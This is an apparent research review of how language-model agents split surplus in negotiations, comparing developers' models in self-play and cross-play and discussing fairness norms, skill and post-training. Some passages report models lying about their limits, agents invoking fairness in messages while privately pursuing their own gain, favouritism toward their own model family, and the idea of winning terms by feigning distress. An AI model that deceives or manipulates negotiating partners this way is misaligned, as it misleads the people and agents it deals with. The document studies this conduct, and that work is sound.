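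People may also agree on a norm but not on how much self-interest it allows. *How norms can generate conflict* (Winter, Rauhut and Helbing, 2009) treats this as a separate source of conflict. For example, two agents might both consider half of a surplus fair, but one might settle for 40% while the other refuses anything below 49%. Researchers could find this difference between models by asking for the lowest offer each would accept, but not by asking only which division is fairest.

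#### A deal that favours one side

*Startup Contracting and Entrepreneur-Investor Bargaining* (2026) reports an experiment in which agreements were closer to the investors' fairness norm than to the entrepreneurs'. Participants playing the two roles negotiated over shares in a company and then said what they considered fair. Entrepreneurs ended up between 5.8 and 13.1 percentage points below the share they considered fair, while investors got about what they considered fair or slightly more. Because participants answered after bargaining, they may have adjusted their views to the result.

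A deal can be one-sided without a tough negotiator, because the more generous side may give away more than it has to. In the grid, the small Llama model gives GPT-5 mini 68% of the money, even though GPT-5 mini would have accepted almost nothing.

#### Convergence

Babcock and colleagues also tried to bring negotiators' views closer together by having half of the pairs first list the weaknesses in their own case. Only 4% of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others, and the average gap between their predictions fell from about $21,800 to $4,700. In earlier work by the same group, telling people about the bias had not helped, because they expected only the other side to be biased. A prompt could ask an agent to make the same list, though the agent might then concede too much to a partner that had not made one.

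People can also learn a common norm by interacting repeatedly, but the norms they already have may limit what they learn. *Pre-existing fairness concerns restrict the cultural evolution and generalization of inequitable norms* describes an experiment with 326 children in Switzerland. The researchers divided them arbitrarily into "triangles" and "circles", suggested a way to play a bargaining game, and repeatedly paired children from opposite groups. An unequal norm would have let the children coordinate, but their existing concern for fairness hindered its development.

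A researcher would need both self-play and cross-play to tell these outcomes apart in language models. If norms prevent deals, different models should agree less often than copies of the same model do. If one side dominates, the agreement rate may stay the same while one model earns more than half of the total across both roles. To detect convergence, the researcher must run several rounds and check which model changed its offers. The final deal may look like a shared norm even if only one model moved toward the other.

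## Experiments that pair different models

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports 9,840 negotiations between language models, including 1,440 between models from different developers. All 1,440 ended in a deal, although in theory agents with incompatible demands end up with nothing. The split depended heavily on which model bought and which sold.

### Nine models and a supply contract

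In the experiment, a seller makes a product for $30 a unit and a buyer resells it for $60. They negotiate a quantity and a total payment. Demand averages either 80 or 40 units. The buyer knows which, while the seller knows only that the two are equally likely.

Suppose demand is high and the buyer and seller agree on 80 units. Because sales vary around the average, the buyer can expect to sell about 76 units for $4,560. The units cost the seller $2,400 to make, so the surplus is about $2,160. A payment of $2,400 gives all of it to the buyer, $4,560 gives all of it to the seller, and $3,480 splits it equally. When demand is low, 40 units create a surplus of only about $960. A seller who wants an equal split therefore doesn't know which payment would produce one.

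The agents took turns making offers, each with a written message, for up to ten rounds. If they reached no deal, both got nothing. The prompts included the profit formulas and an instruction to reject any contract that would lose money, but no suggestions about what to offer. The prompts also set a patience level for each agent, and both agents knew both levels. At a level of 0.9, a profit loses 10% of its value with every extra round, and at 0.4 it loses 60%.

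Liang and Xu tested three models from each developer, starting with 2,160 self-play negotiations. The table shows the buyer's average share of the surplus.

| Developer | Strongest model | Middle model | Older or weaker model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 37.9% (GPT-5.2) | 41.9% (GPT-5-mini) | 39.8% (GPT-4o-mini) | 40% |
| Google | 53.9% (Gemini-3-Pro) | 51.4% (Gemini-3-Flash) | 44.3% (Gemini-2.5-Flash) | 50% |
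| Alibaba | 91.4% (Qwen3-Max) | 66.8% (Qwen3-32B) | 52.7% (Qwen2.5-14B) | 70% |

Developers differ more clearly here than in the ultimatum offers in Polachek and colleagues' study. By a rough calculation, grouping the nine models by developer accounts for about 64% of the variation in their averages, while a random grouping would account for about 25% on average. Of the 280 ways to sort nine models into three groups of three, only two others account for as much.

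The Qwen average is still a poor guide to any one Qwen model. Qwen models range from 53% to 91%, a wider spread than the 30-point gap between the Qwen and OpenAI averages. Qwen2.5-14B is much closer to Gemini-3-Pro than to Qwen3-Max.

### Deals between different models

The self-play negotiations ended in agreement 98.9% of the time, and mixed pairs did no worse. All 1,440 negotiations between the three developers' strongest models ended in a deal, as did all 480 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini. The three strongest models had also always agreed in self-play, so mixing them did not change their agreement rate.

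This differs sharply from the calculation based on Araujo and Uhlig's ultimatum game, in which a third of the mixed pairings failed. A refusal ends the ultimatum game, but in the supply negotiation it usually just leads to another round, so agents that begin far apart have time to make concessions. The negotiation prompts also told both sides what counts as an unacceptable contract, which may have discouraged them from refusing a profitable one as unfair.

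The next table gives the buyer's share for every combination of the three strongest models. Self-play results are on the diagonal. The figure for Qwen buying from GPT is calculated from the other averages that Liang and Xu report.

| Buyer | GPT-5.2 sells | Gemini-3-Pro sells | Qwen3-Max sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 54.3% | 53.9% | 79.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59.1% | 61.2% | 91.4% |

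Against the other two developers' models, Gemini averaged 66.7% of the surplus as a buyer and 47.9% as a seller. GPT averaged 54.7% and 43.3%. Qwen kept 27.3% as a seller, the lowest figure in either role.

When buyers face the same seller, Qwen always gets the most, so it is the most successful buyer of the three. It is also the least successful seller, and gave every buyer a good deal. Gemini's 66.7% makes it look like the best buyer because half of its purchases were from Qwen.

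When two different models were paired, the result usually fell between their self-play results. GPT buyers got 38% from GPT sellers and Qwen buyers got 91% from Qwen sellers, while buyers in the two mixed pairings got 59% and 66%.

Some mixed pairs also wasted part of the surplus by choosing poor contract terms. The surplus was 8.1% below the maximum when Qwen sold to GPT and 6.0% below when it sold to Gemini. The shortfall was under 2% when Qwen was the buyer. In three of the 480 deals in which Qwen sold to another developer's model, one side accepted a loss.

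#### How much patience matters

A player who loses 60% of their profit by waiting should accept a poor offer sooner than one who loses 10%. In self-play, buyers averaged 70.9% of the surplus when they were much more patient than the seller, and 40.2% when the seller was much more patient. The game's equilibrium predicts a much larger gap, with buyers getting about 91% and 13%. All nine models split the surplus more equally than the equilibrium predicts, which could reflect a preference for equality or a failure to fully use a strong position.

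Liang and Xu report that patience accounts for 90% of the explained variation in the buyer's share. However, the four factors they analyzed (patience, level of demand, who makes the first offer and model capability) together explain only 15% of the total variation. The developer was not one of the factors, so the 90% figure can't show that patience matters more than the choice of developer.

In negotiations between models from different developers, the buyer's average share ranged from 46% to 81% depending on patience, and from 43% to 79% depending on which models were buying and selling. By this comparison, patience and the choice of models matter about equally.

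A company can give its agent a prompt with a patience value that differs from the company's own. When the company's true value was 0.9, five of the nine models earned more on average as buyers if the prompt gave a lower value. As sellers, all nine did best on average when the prompt gave the true value.

### Skill, norm or habit of wording

Skill and norms should have different effects when two models swap roles. A more skilful negotiator should do better in both roles, while a model that follows a norm favouring buyers should do well as a buyer and badly as a seller. Averaging a model's share over both roles cancels out the effect of such a norm and leaves any general advantage.

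| Pair | Buyer's share in each model's self-play | Average share over both roles when they meet |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini | 38% and 42% | 59% and 41% |
| Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5.2 | 54% and 38% | 56% and 44% |
| Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max | 54% and 91% | 59% and 41% |
| GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max | 38% and 91% | 54% and 46% |

The two GPT models seem to differ in skill. Their self-play results are only 4 points apart, but when they played each other, GPT-5.2 took 52% as the buyer and 65% as the seller. As the seller, it held out an average of 0.43 rounds longer.

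GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max show nearly the opposite pattern. Their self-play results are 54 points apart, but GPT's general advantage over Qwen is small. Qwen differs mainly in that buyers do well whenever it takes part, whether as buyer or seller.

A tendency to favor buyers may still have nothing to do with fairness. According to Liang and Xu, Qwen3-Max as a seller tends to respond with its cost plus a margin. A seller who adds 10% to the cost of 80 units asks for $2,640 and keeps 11% of the surplus, close to the 9% that Qwen sellers kept in self-play. Qwen might treat cost plus a small margin as a fair price, or it might use this method because it is easier than working out what the goods are worth to the buyer.

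#### Evidence for skill

Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) describes an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models, which Yale publicised on 5 December 2026. The article names neither the models nor the winner, but its description matches an April study by a mostly Yale team, *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026). In that study, five models haggled over 600 products from Craigslist and Amazon, and each model bought from and sold to every model, including itself.

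Each agent was given the worst price it could accept but not the other side's limit. The table covers the 400 of 600 cases in which some price would have benefited both sides. The shares are calculated from completed deals only.

| Model | Share as buyer | Share as seller | Average over both roles | Deals reached as buyer | Deals reached as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 47% | 77% | 62% | 98% | 96% |
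| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 73% | 59% | 97% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 34% | 58% | 46% | 94% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | 50% | 42% | 94% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 58% | 41% | 86% | 95% |

The two leading models came first and second in both roles, as expected if the models differ in skill. A model's developer does not predict its results well, since OpenAI's two models are 16 points apart on average and Google's are 18 points apart.

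As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its lowest acceptable price, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It then made the fastest concessions and still closed 96% of its deals. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, but it got the smallest share and reached the fewest deals. An aggressive first offer is therefore different from a firm demand, and only a firm demand creates the deadlock that theory predicts.

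In the other 200 cases, no price could benefit both sides, so the right outcome was no deal. But when o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold below its limit 11.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 9.5% of the time. Their prompts prohibited such sales, so these deals were errors regardless of which fairness norm the models followed.

Bergemann and colleagues' prompts also advised every model to open aggressively and concede in shrinking steps, including any model that would otherwise have proposed an equal split. The tournament therefore partly measured how well each model carried out that strategy.

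In a separate training experiment, Bergemann and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had conducted with itself. This roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus, but they reached deals less often. Reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1 then restored the deal rate but reversed some of the gain in share. Post-training can therefore make models from the same family bargain very differently, even though neither stage taught them a principle of fair division.

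#### Business cases and unequal agents

Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, used cases from an MBA negotiation course to compare thirteen models with one another and with students. They represent each model's skill by a single number, θ. When models i and j negotiate, the expected difference between their shares depends on

(θ_i − θ_j) + an effect of speaking first + an effect of the scenario and its roles.

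Every model played both roles equally often, so a model that favoured recruiters over job candidates, for example, would gain in one role and lose in the other, and its θ would barely change. The ranking can be used to identify the strongest negotiator, but not to detect a norm about which role deserves more.

Zhu and colleagues also gave the models a program that prompted them to track what the other side wanted and plan each round. They measured the two sides' combined gain when copies of one model negotiated a job offer with several terms, such as salary and location. Each side could increase that total by conceding on terms that mattered more to the other.

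| Negotiators | Without the program | With the program |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.960 | 0.970 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.903 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.805 | 0.895 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 | 0.860 |
| 23 pairs of MBA students | 0.874 | – |

The program helped the weaker models most, which suggests that they had missed useful trades rather than rejected them on principle. But this shows only how much the two sides created together, and a pair can create the maximum and still divide it very unequally.

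Models also differ in how often they lie, which the final price may not show. Zhu and colleagues report lie rates of about 40% for Gemini-3-Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with single digits to the low teens for xAI's models. A model that lies about its limits may win a larger share than an honest model with the same view of what division is fair.

Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes a study of shopping agents in which buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more than buyers whose agents matched the seller's. Weaker seller agents lost up to 14% of their profit. These losses may be closer in dollars than in percentages, because profit is only part of the price. If a shop makes $14 on a $100 sale, lowering the price by 2% cuts its profit by about 14%.

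Stanford HAI also gives the example of an agent that paid $900 for an iPhone despite having a $500 budget. The agent failed to follow an instruction, so its overpayment is weak evidence of what it treats as a fair price.

Stronger models also did better in Project Deal and Project Swap, but Anthropic used only Claude models in both, and results within one family may not apply to others. In the supply negotiations, for example, capability predicted which model gained when two GPT models were paired, but Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's strongest model, was the worst seller of the three.

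#### Removing the words

Wording can affect a negotiation even when the models have the same skill and norms. A polite model might soften a firm offer with an apology, and the other side might then ask for more. Vaccaro and colleagues found that agents with warmer prompts reached more deals but got a smaller share of the gains from those deals.

Liang and Xu repeated their self-play experiment without messages, so the agents exchanged only numbers and acceptances. They report that the differences between developers remained. None of the Qwen models' shares changed detectably, so Qwen's lean toward buyers does not depend on its messages.

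Messages may matter more for the gap between OpenAI's and Google's models. Without them, the buyer's share rose from 41.9% to 51.3% for GPT-5-mini and fell from 51.4% for Gemini-3-Flash. This eliminated the roughly 10-point gap and probably reversed the models' order.

A model's talk of fairness also did not reliably predict how evenly its deals were split. GPT-5.2 often referred to fair splits in its written reasoning, but its self-play deals gave the seller 62%. Liang and Xu also used a language model to look for agents that appealed to fairness in their messages while privately reasoning about their own gain. They found such cases across the models, at rates that varied by developer and role.

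#### What would tell them apart

Liang and Xu do not identify a cause for the differences between developers. They note that if human feedback pushed all models in the same direction, it could not explain why Qwen favours buyers and OpenAI's models favour sellers. But developers may use different feedback, so post-training could still be the cause.

A researcher could learn more about the differences without training any models, for example by keeping the payoffs but calling the sides "player A" and "player B". If Qwen's lean disappeared, it would have come from associations with buying and selling, such as putting the customer first, rather than from a general rule for dividing money.

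Another experiment would show the models both sides' profits next to each possible contract. A model that sells at a low price because it can't estimate the buyer's gain should then raise its price, but a model that treats a small margin as fair should not.

The researcher could also have each model act as an arbitrator, with full information and nothing to gain, and name a fair payment. If Qwen3-Max chose an equal split as arbitrator but still sold for 9% of the surplus, its low prices would not reflect its own judgment of fairness. If it instead gave the buyer 90% as arbitrator, a norm would be a much better explanation for those prices.

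### Regard for a model's own family

A model might also treat its partner differently depending on the partner's model family. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) studied how five models treated other models in seven settings. They use "welfare regard" to mean a tendency to consider possible benefit or harm to others for their own sake, not because they are useful. The settings included working with an assistant model that expressed distress and designing experiments on other models.

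Claude Opus 4.8 generally showed the most regard. For example, it was the most likely to support a distressed assistant and to let the models in its experiments leave an interaction. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, generally came second, ahead of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3.

Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more regard for models in their own families than for other models. Claude's regard for another model also increased when Claude had to give up less to help, when the other model had more parameters, and when that model expressed more distress.

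These results describe behaviour but don't establish the motive behind it. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* points out that even if Claude shares resources with an agent that can offer nothing in return, it may be doing so to further some larger goal. The settings also differ from bargaining, where one side's gain is usually the other's loss.

If the preference does extend to bargaining, it would complicate comparisons between self-play and cross-play. A model might offer its own copies better terms, so a worse result with a different model might not come from a clash of norms. A researcher could check for this by keeping the opponent the same and changing only its stated name, calling it "Claude" in half of the negotiations and "Gemini" in the rest. Any difference in the offers would then come from the label.

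Regard for others could also explain offers above half, which the Fehr-Schmidt formula cannot. A player who values the other player's gain for its own sake might offer more than half, especially if the other player seemed distressed. An agent could then get better terms by pretending to be distressed or by claiming to belong to its partner's model family.

### Whether a mixed population would settle on one norm

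In a market, agents would meet many partners, and their norms might grow more alike. No one seems to have tested this by having models from different families divide money repeatedly and recording whether they settle on a common split. Each of Liang and Xu's negotiations was separate, so no agent could use what it learned from one partner with the next.

The closest evidence comes from mixed groups in other games. In the shared lake experiment, a single agent that Kumar and colleagues had trained on antisocial documents ruined every group it joined. It did not adopt the more restrained habits of the other four agents.

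A suitable experiment would give agents a record of their past deals and repeatedly pair them with new partners. The researcher would measure each model's self-play split before and after these pairings. If Qwen sellers began asking other Qwen models for more after dealing with Gemini, they would have learned a new standard rather than merely yielded to a tough partner. The model whose original split was closest to the final one would have gained most from the change. Stastny and colleagues' results suggest this would be the model least willing to adapt.

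A market could also change because companies replace their agents, even if no model learns. Suppose buyers and sellers could each choose one of the three strongest models and cared only about their share in Liang and Xu's results. Every buyer would choose Qwen3-Max, which gets the most from each of the three sellers. Sellers facing Qwen would choose GPT-5.2, which concedes 59%, compared with 61% for Gemini-3-Pro and 91% for Qwen.

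The market would then have a single typical split, about 59% for the buyer, but no shared norm. Each side would have picked the model that suited its role, and two copies of either model would still divide the surplus very differently. The result also depends on these particular versions and prompts. A new release that sold as firmly as GPT-5.2 and bought as well as Qwen3-Max could replace both.
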